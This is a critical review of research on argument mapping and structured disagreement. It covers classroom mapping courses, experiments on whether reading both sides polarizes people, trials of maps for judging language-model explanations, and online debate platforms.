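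The researchers measured reasoning with Logical Reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, in which students read a short argument and, for example, identify an assumption it needs. Another 56 freshmen, who didn't take the seminar, took the same tests. Half the students started with one version of the test and half with the other, and each took the remaining version 85 days later, so that a difference in difficulty between the versions wouldn't be mistaken for improvement. The seminar's effect size was 0.71, with a margin of error from 0.37 to 1.04. Cullen and colleagues compare the seminar students' improvement to the gap between the median scores at a top-10 and a top-30 law school.

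Some of that advantage comes from a difference in starting scores. The seminar students averaged 15.9 questions right on the first test, and the comparison group averaged 17.4. People with low first scores tend to gain more, partly because some of them were having a bad day. In this sample, each extra question right on the first test went with a gain about 0.4 questions smaller, so the comparison group's 1.5-question lead would reduce its expected gain by about 0.6. When Cullen and colleagues adjusted for first scores, the seminar's advantage fell from 2.12 questions to 1.5, with a margin of error from 0.67 to 2.34. That is still a clear benefit, but closer to a medium effect than a large one.

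The researchers also compared essays by 15 seminar students with essays by students in a large introductory philosophy course. For one unit of one semester, both groups read the same texts and wrote on the same topics. A grader who did not know who wrote each essay or what the study was about marked all 15 seminar essays and 44 randomly chosen essays from the introductory course. The seminar essays scored higher for structure (6.7 against 5.3), accuracy (6.9 against 5.5) and understanding of the arguments (7.5 against 5.8). The overall effect size was 0.87, but with so few essays the margin of error was wide (0.26 to 1.48). The researchers had no essays from before the course, so the seminar students may already have been better writers.

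Princeton's enrollment rules did not let the researchers assign students to the seminar at random, so they looked for comparison students among freshmen who had wanted to join but found it full. The two groups had similar intended majors and SAT scores. They may still have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure, such as how hard they tried on the second test. Most of the comparison students took part for $20, while the seminar students had just spent a semester with the people running the study.

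A larger problem is that the comparison students received no training in argument analysis. Besides diagrams, the seminar students got small classes, hours of practice on difficult texts and weekly personal feedback. Suppose a third group had done everything the seminar students did but had written out premises and conclusions in ordinary prose. If that group had gained 2 questions, the diagrams would account for only 0.6 of the seminar students' 2.6-question gain, but if it had gained half a question, they would account for most of it. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot distinguish these cases. In 2018 they were running laboratory experiments to separate them, with some beginners learning from diagrams and others from matching prose.

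### The Melbourne courses

The best-known mapping courses before Princeton's were at the University of Melbourne, where the philosopher Tim van Gelder and his colleagues began teaching critical thinking through long practice at mapping in the late 1990s, using software they had developed. Students took the California Critical Thinking Skills Test at the start and end of the semester, and their better score counted for 5 percent of the course grade, which gave them a reason to try both times. Van Gelder reported improvements of about 0.8 standard deviations "semester after semester" in *How do you help your students to achieve really worthwhile gains* (2006).

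That figure is a gain from one test to the next, with no comparison group, so it isn't equivalent to Princeton's 0.71. Measured the same way, the Princeton seminar students gained 0.77 and the students outside the seminar gained 0.11.

Van Gelder had designed the method, the software and the course materials, and he had been the only teacher. In *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* (2004), Twardy writes that he suspected most of the gains came from the founder's enthusiasm, a well-known effect in education. He took over the teaching to find out, though he was an inexperienced postdoc from another university, and came away convinced that the maps themselves helped. His experience makes it less likely that the method works only for its inventor, but he taught van Gelder's course and had no parallel class doing the same work in prose.

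Álvarez Ortiz (2007), in *Does Philosophy Improve Critical Thinking Skills?*, put the Melbourne results in context with a meta-analysis, which converts the results of many studies to a common scale and averages them. She collected 119 results from 52 studies of undergraduates and estimated how much students gained in one semester. The main groups were:

| Type of course | Results | Average gain (standard deviations) |
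|---|---|---|
| Critical thinking in philosophy departments, with mapping | 10 | 0.68 |
| The seven of those with the most mapping practice | 7 | 0.78 |
| Critical thinking in philosophy departments, without mapping | 16 | 0.34 |
| Critical thinking in other departments | 5 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary philosophy | 6 | 0.26 |
| Other subjects, with no special effort to teach critical thinking | 55 | 0.12 |

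Students in mapping courses gained about twice as much as students in other critical thinking courses. But the courses also differed in their teachers, students and amount of homework, so the averages don't show how much of the difference came from the maps. One of the ordinary philosophy courses used the Keller Plan, in which students must master each unit before starting the next, and its gain was well above the average for its group. Without that course and a course in logic, the average gain for ordinary philosophy would drop from 0.26 to 0.19. Álvarez Ortiz inferred that the way a subject is taught can matter more than the subject. The way mapping courses are taught could likewise matter more than the maps. Her thesis also isn't independent evidence, since van Gelder had the idea for it and supervised it, and his team had already collected much of the data.

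*Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) reports an update covering 26 studies, with an average gain of about 0.7. The 15 most intensive courses averaged 0.85, which van Gelder saw as a sign that more mapping produces more improvement. But he counted a course as intensive if it had a lot of homework and highly skilled instructors as well as a lot of mapping, so the homework and instructors might explain some of the larger gain.

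### Maps as a tool for teachers

Eva van der Brugge (2018), who worked on the Princeton study, reviewed a 2011–2012 Melbourne project in her doctoral thesis at Melbourne, *The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking*. The project combined mapping with other proven teaching techniques in the hope of dramatic gains, but the results were mixed, and problems with the study's methods made them hard to interpret. She still thinks mapping has the best evidence of any method for teaching critical thinking, but concludes that it probably works as a medium for good teaching.

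Suppose a student maps the argument that employers will cut jobs because they must raise prices and will therefore sell less. If the student puts the claims about prices and sales under separate brackets, as though each supported the conclusion alone, an instructor can quickly spot the mistake and point to it. In an essay, the same student could hide the mistake by joining the two claims with "moreover". On this account, the diagram helps mostly by making feedback faster and more specific.

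Some evidence suggests that feedback contributes to students' gains in argument mapping courses. Dwyer (2011), in *The Evaluation of Argument Mapping as a Learning Tool*, describes a course in which some students got automatic feedback on their mapping exercises and others did not. The feedback told students only whether an answer was correct, yet those who received it gained 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.22 for the others. Both groups made maps, so the maps alone can't explain the difference. Van Gelder also considers good feedback essential, and says a shortage of people who can give it is a key obstacle to wider use of mapping.

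### Two tests, two answers

How much mapping seems to help also depends on the test. Cullen and colleagues cite studies in which students took both the California test and LSAT questions. The students improved only slightly on the LSAT questions, where the effects were a third as large. Nobody knows exactly why, but the California test has several faults that could contribute to the difference.

Researchers usually give one version of the test before a course and another after it. According to Cullen and colleagues, the two versions differ in difficulty and share some questions, either unchanged or trivially edited. If the second version is easier, or if students remember questions from the first, scores will rise even if nobody has learned to reason better. Dwyer adds that the test is entirely multiple choice, so students can guess, and that it measures whether they can recognize a good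 answer but not whether they could produce one.

Cullen and colleagues also fault the test for low internal consistency, meaning that scores on questions meant to measure the same skill don't correlate well. Its developers report better figures, between 0.74 and 0.84, where 1 is perfect. Either way, inconsistency is a poor explanation for the larger effects. Random noise increases the spread of scores, and effect sizes are calculated by dividing by that spread, so a noisy test should make effects look smaller. Repeated questions and mismatched versions are more likely causes.

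The LSAT is more reliable, and its scores correlate well with how students later do in their studies. This makes the Princeton result more convincing than an equal gain on the California test would be. But van der Brugge warns that even a reliable critical thinking test may measure little more than intelligence or careful reading. She would drop the "muddled concept" of critical thinking and teach students to read well and understand the basic structure of arguments. The LSAT and the Princeton essays fit that narrower aim, but neither shows whether students got better at questions like the minimum wage, which also depend on evidence and values.

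### Maps against outlines in Galway

Dwyer came closest to testing the diagram by itself. At the National University of Ireland, Galway, he randomly assigned 101 students to two versions of a critical thinking course. Both versions used the same recorded lectures, word for word, and the same exercises. Students in one version saw and built maps with boxes, arrows and colors, while those in the other used outlines, which indent lines of text to show what supports or opposes what. Two instructors each taught one class of each kind. The course had six weekly two-hour classes and took eight weeks including testing. A third group of 33 students took only the tests. They had wanted to take the course but had scheduling conflicts, so they were not randomly assigned.

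Only 81 of the 134 students who began the course took the final California test. The table shows the average percentage of questions each group got right before and after the course. Each question counts toward more than one of the skills.

| Skill | Mapping | Outlining | No course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 48 → 51 | 44 → 50 | 41 → 43 |
| Analysis | 55 → 67 | 49 → 72 | 45 → 58 |
| Evaluation | 46 → 45 | 41 → 41 | 36 → 34 |
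| Inference | 44 → 47 | 40 → 46 | 41 → 43 |
| Inductive reasoning | 49 → 59 | 42 → 58 | 40 → 50 |
| Deductive reasoning | 46 → 42 | 45 → 42 | 40 → 36 |

The last column shows why gains on this test are hard to trust. Students who took no course scored 13 points higher on analysis the second time and 4 points lower on deductive reasoning. The before and after tests were different versions, so these changes may reflect differences in the questions more than changes in the students. Dwyer therefore did not treat the changes as gains, and instead compared the groups' final scores, adjusting for their first ones.

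On that comparison, overall scores did not differ reliably among the three groups, and mapping did no better than outlining on any skill. In analysis, the outliners beat the students who took no course, while the mappers narrowly missed doing so. In inductive reasoning, both groups beat the students who took no course, although the test for any difference among the three groups fell just short of significance.

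The published account is more favorable to mapping than the thesis. The abstract of Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2011), *The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping*, reports that the mappers scored higher on evaluation and inductive reasoning than the students who took no course. It also says the mappers did no better than the outliners, but it omits the overall scores. In the thesis, the advantage on evaluation is reliable only when Dwyer combines the mappers with the outliners. With six scores and several ways of comparing three groups, one or two differences could easily appear by chance.

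The trial doesn't prove that maps and outlines are equally good, because it could have missed a modest advantage for either format. Dwyer had calculated that he needed about 40 students in each group, but he finished with an average of 27, enough to reliably detect only a difference of at least about three quarters of a standard deviation. The course also had only about 12 hours of classes. To keep the two versions alike, the Galway instructors gave little feedback, which may be what makes maps useful. Princeton's seminar included feedback but didn't compare maps with prose.

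Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that boxes and arrows are essential. An outline also makes a writer decide which claims support which, and most of the benefit may come from making those decisions. In another of Dwyer's experiments, students who built maps or outlines from a text remembered more of its argument right afterward than students who summarized it. The maps again had no advantage over the outlines.

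Dwyer also looked for changes beyond the California test. Students answered open-ended questions about real-world problems in writing, and trained raters scored the complexity of their reasoning. The three groups did not differ reliably at the end of the course or six months later, although by then only 40 students remained. A questionnaire about attitudes to thinking found no difference in open-mindedness. Complex reasoning and open-mindedness are closer to what advocates of structured disagreement hope to improve than performance on LSAT questions is.

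Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2012), in *An evaluation of argument mapping as a method of enhancing critical thinking*, later tried an eight-week online mapping course with 74 students and used a different test, which includes open-ended questions. The mapping students did better than students who got no instruction, overall and on analyzing arguments. But this trial had no outlining group, so like the Princeton study, it shows only that a course with maps is better than no course.

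### Mapping compared with other good teaching

Critical thinking courses without argument maps also work. *Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically* (Abrami, Bernard and colleagues, 2015) pooled several hundred results from elementary school to adult education and found an average effect of 0.30. A summary of that meta-analysis, Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023), gives an average of 0.26 for undergraduates. Princeton's 0.71 is more than twice either average.

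Weak study designs probably don't explain the whole gap, because weaker designs produced only slightly bigger effects in Abrami and colleagues' first, broader set of studies. Studies that tested a single group before and after a course averaged 0.39, those with a comparison group but no random assignment averaged 0.33, and randomized experiments averaged 0.30.

The type of teaching made a bigger difference. Courses that combined discussion, realistic problems and mentoring averaged 0.57, though only 19 results fell into this category. The Princeton seminar had all three elements, since students discussed real philosophy papers in small groups and received individual feedback from instructors. Its margin of error, 0.37 to 1.04, includes 0.57, so a seminar with the same teaching and no diagrams might have done nearly as well.

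It is also unclear how long the benefits last, because Cullen and colleagues tested students at the end of the semester, when the practice was fresh. Huber and Kuncel (2016), in *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?*, found that students' critical thinking improves substantially over a normal college education, and that curriculum-wide programs to improve it do not necessarily add to the long-term gains. Those programs were not mapping seminars, but students who didn't take a mapping seminar could similarly catch up over the rest of college.

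A larger body of research hasn't settled these questions. Of the 45 studies in *Charting the field*, 34 were quasi-experiments, which compared groups or conditions without fully random assignment, and 26 had fewer than 50 participants. The studies also measured different things, from standardized tests to course grades, and 16 either gave students no training in the mapping tool or did not say whether they had. The review concludes that mapping is likely to be effective "in limited controlled pedagogical contexts", and that small samples and inconsistent methods make it hard to generalize further. This conclusion seems about right for courses as a whole, but it is generous as a claim about the diagrams themselves.

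In 2015 van Gelder wrote that nobody had run a large randomized trial comparing a mapping course with an otherwise similar course without maps, and recent work has not filled the gap. Fairleigh Dickinson University (FDU, 2026) announced a meta-analysis, published in May 2026, that found mapping tools can improve learning, particularly for multilingual students. Pooling small studies gives a more precise average, but that average will combine the effect of mapping with the effect of any extra practice or feedback the mapping students got.

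Two recent preregistered experiments tested a different kind of training. In the first, described in *Rational Thinking and Argument Evaluation in Higher Education Students* (2026), 149 students took a short computer lesson on either biases and rational decisions or reading strategies. The rationality lesson improved rational thinking, but it did not improve argument evaluation more than the reading lesson did. Both groups evaluated arguments better when tested again a week later, possibly just because they had taken the test before. Early results from the second experiment were similar. These findings are a reason to be cautious about the Melbourne gains, and about assuming that a general lesson in reasoning will help students evaluate arguments.

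### Building a map and being handed one

A student in the Princeton seminar spent about 100 hours on argument maps, including classes and homework, while someone who asks a chatbot about the minimum wage might spend three minutes on the answer. Even if the maps caused all of the seminar's benefits, that wouldn't show that reading a single map affects how people reason.

Students may gain less from a finished map than from building one, because building one requires them to find the conclusion, decide which claims depend on each other and supply the missing premises. Cullen and colleagues designed their seminar around this work and had instructors avoid doing it for the students. A chatbot that provides a complete map does all of this work for the reader. But the reader may only want to understand one dispute, and a good map could help with that even if it doesn't improve their reasoning in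 general.

The classroom studies also provide little evidence about polarization. Cullen and colleagues assessed students' test scores and essays, not their views on abortion or their feelings about classmates who disagreed. To learn how a prepared account of a dispute affects its readers, researchers have to give one to people on both sides and see what changes, as they did in an experiment about a border wall.

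## Experiments on reading both sides or reading a map

Reading experiments can isolate the effect of a format better than the classroom studies. When researchers randomly assign people to read the same argument as prose or as a map, differences in teachers, homework or motivation can't explain the result. But participants usually read for only a few minutes, often for pay, and answer questions right afterward, so most of these experiments measure first reactions rather than lasting change.

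### Does reading both sides harden opinions?

One worry about structured disagreement is that balanced material makes divided readers more extreme. This worry comes mostly from an experiment reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with strong, consistent views on capital punishment, half for it and half against. Every student read about two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. Students saw each study's result first, then a description of its methods with criticisms and replies.

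*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) reproduces the results. On a scale from −8 to 8, students who supported capital punishment rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points better conducted than the other, while opponents rated it 1.8 points worse. Lord and colleagues called this biased assimilation. Supporters also said their own views had moved 1.5 points further in favor, and opponents said theirs had moved 1.7 points further against. If people usually respond this way, laying out both sides of the minimum wage debate would push supporters and opponents of a raise further apart.

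At first, after seeing only the results, both groups of students reported shifting their views in the direction of the evidence. For example, supporters moved 0.7 points against capital punishment when a study found no deterrence. After reading the methods and criticisms, both groups reported moving toward their own side, whichever study they had just read. The criticisms may have given them grounds for dismissing evidence they disliked. A structured disagreement also contains many objections, so it could have the same effect.

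However, Lord and colleagues asked students how much their views had changed instead of measuring the views again. Someone who has just argued with a study may feel more convinced without having changed their view. According to *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, a paper on the dispute over violent video games, later researchers found polarization in the change people reported but not in their actual change, which was if anything toward moderation. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), for instance, found substantial biased assimilation in four studies, along with polarization in reported views on capital punishment. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) concludes that mixed evidence does turn moderates into extremists, but infrequently. Some apparent polarization came from neutral people adopting a moderate position.

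The 1979 experiment also had no comparison group, because every student read both studies, so its result doesn't show that mixed evidence hardens opinions. Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure online with 118 people and got much the same pattern, with supporters reporting a shift of 2.6 points in favor and opponents 3.1 points against. They also randomly assigned other people to read different mixtures of studies for and against deterrence. Across these groups, evidence moved supporters and opponents in the same direction, whether they measured reported or actual change.

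In another of their experiments, people watched videos for or against raising the minimum wage. A full dose of favorable videos raised the minimum wage that Democrats wanted by $1.51 and the one Republicans wanted by $0.80. A full dose of unfavorable videos lowered these figures by $1.38 and $1.05. Both parties moved in the direction of the videos each time, so the gap between them changed less than their views did.

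Biased assimilation has held up better than polarization. Guess and Coppock's participants also rated the study they agreed with more highly. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer scrutinizing arguments against their beliefs, try harder to refute them and judge them weaker. Apparently people can rate an opposing study poorly and still learn from it.

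Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that even real polarization would not prove that people were biased. Suppose one reader has good reason to distrust comparisons between neighboring states, and another has good reason to distrust comparisons over time. If two studies conflict and one study uses each method, each reader can reasonably discount a different study.

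Writers may be able to reduce biased assimilation. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments, one on evidence about social issues and one on impressions of people's personalities. In both, prompting people to consider the opposite possibility reduced bias more than telling them to be fair and unbiased. For example, a reader of a death penalty study might ask whether its methods would look as sound if it had reached the other conclusion. The researchers used explicit instructions and also materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable, which is roughly what an objection in an argument map is meant to do.

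### Civil and hostile counterarguments

Perhaps people harden their positions only when someone challenges the views they care about most. Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, tested this in five experiments. They asked people to name a political issue they cared deeply about and state their position, then had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, write arguments tailored to that position.

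In the first two experiments, participants read four short arguments that were all for their position, all against it, or two of each, and wrote down their thoughts about each one. The 1,782 people in the first experiment had an average certainty of 97 out of 100. Among people who read only supporting arguments, 9 percent of responses disparaged the argument, compared with 25 percent among people who read only opposing ones. Yet reading opposing or mixed arguments did not make people more extreme or more certain. In the second experiment, when the instructions told people to focus on accuracy, mixed arguments left them slightly less certain, by 0.18 points on a nine-point scale.

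The first experiment could have missed some hardening, because 71 percent of participants started at the top of the certainty scale. But in the third experiment, Velez and Liu showed 2,000 people either an unrelated text or a passionate but civil paragraph attacking their position, and the attack reduced readers' agreement with their own position by half a point on a seven-point scale. This suggests that a writer can follow Mill's advice to put the other side's case forcefully without hardening readers' views, at least if the language stays civil.

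Hostile arguments had a different effect. One supporter of free public college read that the idea was "absolutely absurd" and that it was time to "stop expecting handouts". To avoid the ceiling, Velez and Liu now asked people what costs they would bear for their position, and whether they would defend it in situations such as a public interview. In the fourth experiment, with 2,017 people, hostile arguments raised both scores by nearly 0.2 points. The fifth, with 1,922 people, compared hostile and civil arguments directly:

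| Change compared with an unrelated text | Civil argument | Hostile argument |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to defend the position | −0.22 | −0.02 (not reliable) |
| Willingness to bear costs for it | +0.09 (not reliable) | +0.20 |

Hostile arguments therefore caused hardening on only one of the two measures the second time. Even on that measure, the margins of error for civil and hostile arguments overlap. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* also reports few such boomerang effects among people who saw extreme news sites from the opposing camp. The evidence that hostile arguments harden people's views is weaker than the evidence that civil arguments do not. The civil result matters more for structured disagreement, because a writer can keep the arguments polite.

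The benefits of reading both sides may also last. Well-informed partisans are often more polarized than others, which could be because knowledge polarizes people or because people with strong views follow politics more closely. In *Factual knowledge can reduce attitude polarization*, Stagnaro and Amsalem (2025) gave a randomly chosen group of their 1,011 participants a large set of facts for and against gun control and a modest incentive to learn them. The group learned facts on both sides, and their views on gun policy became more moderate. The effect was still visible a month later. However, readers outside an experiment rarely have an incentive to learn the other side's facts. The experiment also doesn't show whether the facts would have had less effect if people had read a verdict first.

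### The border wall as prose or as a map

Even if reading the other side's case rarely makes people more extreme, a map might help them judge it more fairly. *Short Report on Initial Polarization/Argument Visualization Study* describes a pilot experiment on this by Vidushi Sharma and Simon Cullen, who also led the study of the Princeton mapping seminar. They compare following an argument in prose to playing chess in one's head. Most readers can't keep track of all the claims, so they make up a simpler version of the argument and react to that. Cullen and Sharma suspect that bias enters at this step, and that a map would reduce it by making the argument easier to follow.

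The researchers recruited North Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Most of its workers lean liberal, so they chose a conclusion that most participants would dislike, that the United States should build a wall along its border with Mexico. They adapted the argument from an essay by Hrishikesh Joshi. Participants first rated how much they supported a wall, how happy they were about the idea, how confident they were in their views, and how morally bad they thought people on the other side were. They then read the argument either as prose or as a map with the same content, took a comprehension quiz that determined a bonus, and gave the same ratings again.

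Among prose readers, opponents of the wall judged the argument less intelligent than supporters did. Among map readers, prior views no longer predicted these judgments. Opponents who saw the map thought the argument more intelligent than opponents who read the prose, with an effect size of 0.63 and a margin of error from 0.20 to 1.1. Their feelings about the wall itself also changed a little:

| Opponents' average change on a seven-point scale | Map | Prose | Effect size (margin of error) |
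|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the wall | +0.28 | +0.06 | 0.42 (0.00 to 0.84) |
| Happiness about the wall | +0.21 | −0.12 | 0.58 (0.15 to 1.00) |

These effect sizes make the changes look bigger than they were. Support for the wall rose only 0.22 points more among map readers than among prose readers, and the typical opponent still opposed it. That difference gives a respectable effect size only because most people's support barely changed.

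The map reduced hostility only among opponents of the wall who scored low on a test of reflective thinking. Everyone in the study took this short test, which uses puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Among the low-scoring opponents, those who saw the map rated supporters of the wall as less morally bad than those who read the prose did. The effect size was 0.87, with a margin of error from 0.20 to 1.53. Cullen and Sharma suggest that people who habitually question their first reactions have less need of a map.

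To check whether the map had simply looked clever, the researchers rearranged its claims without regard to logic, producing a similar-looking diagram that contained no argument. Opponents of the wall gave this jumbled map 3.6 for intelligence, and supporters gave it 4.8. It did no better than the prose on any outcome. This counts against the idea that any diagram would impress people, but a jumbled map is also confusing, which could have canceled out any benefit from looking clever.

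People rated a coherent piece of prose no higher than a diagram with the argument removed, which is also odd. Prose readers may have missed most of the argument's structure, as Cullen and Sharma's explanation implies. Or the intelligence ratings may have depended largely on something else, such as whether people agreed with the individual claims.

The number of results is another reason for caution, because some differences would probably look significant by chance. Cullen and Sharma analyzed four ratings, each as a final score and as a change, and divided participants by format, reflective thinking and prior polarization. The intelligence finding has the strongest statistical support, since its p-value of 0.001 would remain significant after a strict correction for 40 tests. But intelligence is not among the four ratings they list as outcomes, so it is unclear whether they planned to focus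 on it. The hostility finding has a p-value of 0.03, which would not remain significant after a correction for even two tests.

The experiment also used only one argument, in favor of a wall, so it tested a way of presenting an argument rather than a structured disagreement. A good map of that argument might bring opponents closer to supporters by making them more receptive to the wall, but it might also make supporters favor the wall more strongly. The experiment didn't test an outline, which had worked about as well as a map in Dwyer's classroom trial.

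Cullen and Sharma planned to repeat the experiment with other arguments. They also wanted to give readers a distracting mental task, which should shrink the map's advantage if their explanation is right. A search for published replications found none. The pilot is a good reason to run a larger experiment, but it is weak evidence that maps reduce polarization.

### Summaries of an online debate

A reader might get some of the same help from a short list of the arguments on each side. Rieger, Shaheen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Healthy Engagement with Online Debates*, tested this in a study led from Delft University of Technology. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. The 212 participants had strong views on legalizing sex selection, abandoning school uniforms or abolishing capital punishment. Each saw a debate page whose 18 comments made three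 arguments for the proposal and three against.

Some participants saw only the comments. Others also saw a summary of the arguments, with either a neutral suggestion to read it, a persuasive one matched to their personality, or a persuasive one chosen at random. Everyone then took a memory test with ten arguments, six from the page and four new ones, and said whether each had appeared on the page.

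The summaries did not improve memory for opposing arguments, whatever suggestion came with them (p = 0.59). People also showed no reliable bias toward remembering their own side, so the summaries had little bias to correct. People correctly answered 68 percent of questions about arguments for their own side and 64 percent of those about opposing arguments.

The researchers suspect the task was too easy to reveal a benefit. The comments were clear and few, and participants spent almost three and a half minutes on the page, with no time limit. They recognized 82.5 percent of the arguments that had appeared but rejected only 42.6 percent of those that had not. A summary might help more with hundreds of rambling comments. The researchers had also chosen the sample size to detect a moderate effect, so they could have missed a small one. All participants could also read the original comments, whereas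 a chatbot's user often sees only the summary.

Participants' views became less extreme, by 0.9 to 1.1 points on a seven-point scale with a summary and 0.6 points without one. People chosen for their strong views tend to give milder answers when asked again, but that doesn't explain why the summary groups moved more. Rieger and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so they treat the difference as a hypothesis to test in another study. If the hypothesis is right, a summary can moderate people's views without helping them remember the opposing arguments.

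### Spotting a model's mistakes

Argument maps can also help people decide whether to believe an AI model. In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a system that turns a language model's explanation of an answer into an interactive argument map. They tested it with 204 people and measured trust calibration, which is how well people accept an AI system's correct answers and reject its mistakes. Someone who accepts or rejects every answer is badly calibrated.

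Each participant worked through 15 puzzles, either verbal or visual. One kind of verbal puzzle asked when a person could have gone to the park, given a list of what they did at other times. The visual puzzles asked for the missing figure in a pattern. Participants gave an answer, read the model's explanation and could then change their answer. For five of the puzzles, the explanation supported a wrong answer. About half the participants saw the explanations as maps, and the rest saw them as text with headings and bullet points. The text contained the same information, so this tested the maps more fairly than a comparison with a dense paragraph would have.

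The table shows how map readers differed from text readers, in percentage points.

| Measure | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate trust: accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones | No reliable difference | −16.5 |
| Over-trust: following the model when it was wrong | −14.4 | No reliable difference |
| Under-trust: rejecting the model when it was right | No reliable difference | +18.6 |
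| Error correction: rejecting a wrong answer and finding the right one | +12.7 | −23.3 |

On verbal puzzles, the maps helped people catch the model's mistakes. Over-trust fell by 14.4 points, which means the average map reader followed about 0.7 fewer of the five mistakes. The benefit came from the hard puzzles, where over-trust fell by 19.9 points and error correction rose by 18.2. Even on those puzzles, appropriate trust, which also covers the model's correct answers, improved by only 5.7 points, just short of statistical significance.

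Some of the improvement may have come from general suspicion of the AI, which protects people from its mistakes but also makes them reject its good answers. The maps reduced over-trust more among people who enjoy effortful thinking, but they also increased under-trust more in that group. One participant wrote that after the model got one thing wrong, "I didn't trust the AI to give me a correct answer".

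On both kinds of puzzle, people were more satisfied with the less useful format, so a company that chose a format by user preference would have chosen the worse one. On verbal puzzles, map readers were 0.76 points less satisfied than text readers, rated the system 0.72 points less usable, and found the task 0.53 points more demanding. On visual puzzles, where maps made decisions worse, map readers were 0.74 points more satisfied and found the explanations more engaging and helpful, although they again found the task more demanding. They spent 28 seconds on each visual puzzle, compared with 37 for text readers. Wang and colleagues think the maps gave them a feeling of understanding that replaced checking.

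The researchers attribute the reversal to how well a map fits the problem. In a verbal puzzle, each box can hold one step of the reasoning, so a reader can look for the step that fails. In a visual puzzle, the boxes describe shapes in words, and the reader has to keep comparing the descriptions with the picture. A dispute about the minimum wage is more like the verbal puzzles, but Wang and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to questions that involve value judgments.

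## Field trials of debate platforms, deliberation and the search for cruxes

Participants in the reading experiments mostly worked alone, on material researchers had prepared. Groups can also lay out a disagreement together, in the comments under a news story, in a chatroom or over a weekend of discussion. Trials with groups are more realistic, but the software, moderators and other participants can also affect the results, so it is harder to tell how much the format contributed.

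### Argument maps under the news

The University of Westminster's *Scholio* project tested whether better software could make people who comment on the news more open-minded. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to different platforms. On Deliberatorium, participants build a shared argument map, so they have to decide which claim each new point supports or opposes. On Pol.is, which organizers have used for public debates in Taiwan, people post short comments and vote on each other's, and the software groups people who vote alike. Deliberatorium users have to give fairly dispassionate reasons, while Pol.is leaves more room for emotion. The researchers also told half of the discussion groups to try to see other people's perspectives.

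The researchers recruited volunteers by posting on a site run by ECPR, a European association of political scientists, and asking colleagues to pass the invitation on to students and social media followers. Volunteers filled out a survey and then spent three weeks reading and commenting on news articles. People who sign up for this are probably more patient with unusual software, and with each other, than typical commenters are.

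*The Effects of Argument Visualization Platforms and Empathy Induction on Emotions* (Morrell, Spada and Smith, 2022) reports an experiment with more than 1,500 participants. Neither platform significantly reduced the negative feelings participants had during the experiment, and neither did the instructions about perspectives. Morrell and colleagues mostly blame the software, which participants found unfamiliar and frustrating.

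This explanation is plausible, though the researchers reached it after seeing the results. If it is right, their measure was also a poor guide to affective polarization, because someone who had come to like their opponents but had spent three weeks struggling with the software could still report many negative feelings. Either way, the frustration is a practical problem, since a newspaper can't give its commenters the semester of coached practice that the Princeton students had.

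The project's main goal was to promote intellectual humility, roughly a willingness to accept that one might be wrong. In *The Potential of Argument Visualization Platforms and Empathy Induction to Promote Humility*, Morrell, Spada and Smith list it as an outcome along with engagement, usability and the quality of deliberation, but their abstract gives no results for any of these. A lighter approach may be enough. In *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse*, D’Alonzo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial of nudges toward humility in people's posts and found that they can work on a range of contentious topics without necessarily reducing engagement.

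Complicated software does not seem to be the only obstacle, because a layout simpler than a map had only limited benefits in one test. The Engaging News Project's *Restructuring Comment Sections* describes the test, with 727 people, of a page that sorted comments on marijuana legalization into three columns covering all sides. The page had some benefits, but compared with having no comment section, it made little difference to polarization, tolerance or knowledge of the arguments for other views.

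### BCause and Kialo

*BCause* (Anastasiou and De Liddo, 2023) compared four versions of the BCause debate platform, which was meant to be as easy to use as social media. The researchers recruited 216 people through Mechanical Turk and held three discussions on each version, with 18 participants in each discussion. They then drew a network of who had interacted with whom.

| Version | Average links per person | Share of possible links | Discussions with no isolated subgroup |
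|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat in time order, with "like" and "thank you" buttons | 2.7 | 14% | 1 of 3 |
| Posts sorted into positions and arguments for and against | 3.4 | 17% | 3 of 3 |
| Sorted posts, a slider for agreement and a card for rating each position | 4.2 | 21% | 3 of 3 |
| Sorted posts, slider, card and direct replies | 4.3 | 20% | 2 of 3 |

Anastasiou and De Liddo conclude that structure makes discussions more cohesive and less polarized, but they didn't measure how far apart participants' views were or how participants felt about opponents. The format itself may also have produced some of the links, because an argument in the sorted versions has to attach to somebody's position, whereas a chat message needn't respond to anyone. Participants were also asked to react to a position with the slider before arguing about it. They could therefore be better connected in the network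 without having listened to each other more carefully.

Participants also answered 20 questions about how involved they felt and how well they could make sense of the debate. The versions didn't differ significantly on any of them. The researchers find this reassuring because it suggests structure doesn't overload people. But they had only 54 people per version and used a strict correction for multiple comparisons, so they could have missed moderate differences. They also paid participants and required at least two contributions from each, so the experiment can't show whether people would choose to use BCause.

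People who use Kialo, a website for branching debates, choose to do so and presumably already want to hear both sides. If discussions there are polite, that may be because of the users rather than the format. Chaudoin and colleagues report that their doctoral students found a week of debate on Kialo far richer than an ordinary seminar, but they had assigned the students to sides and had no comparison class. They present no results from their own research on the platform.

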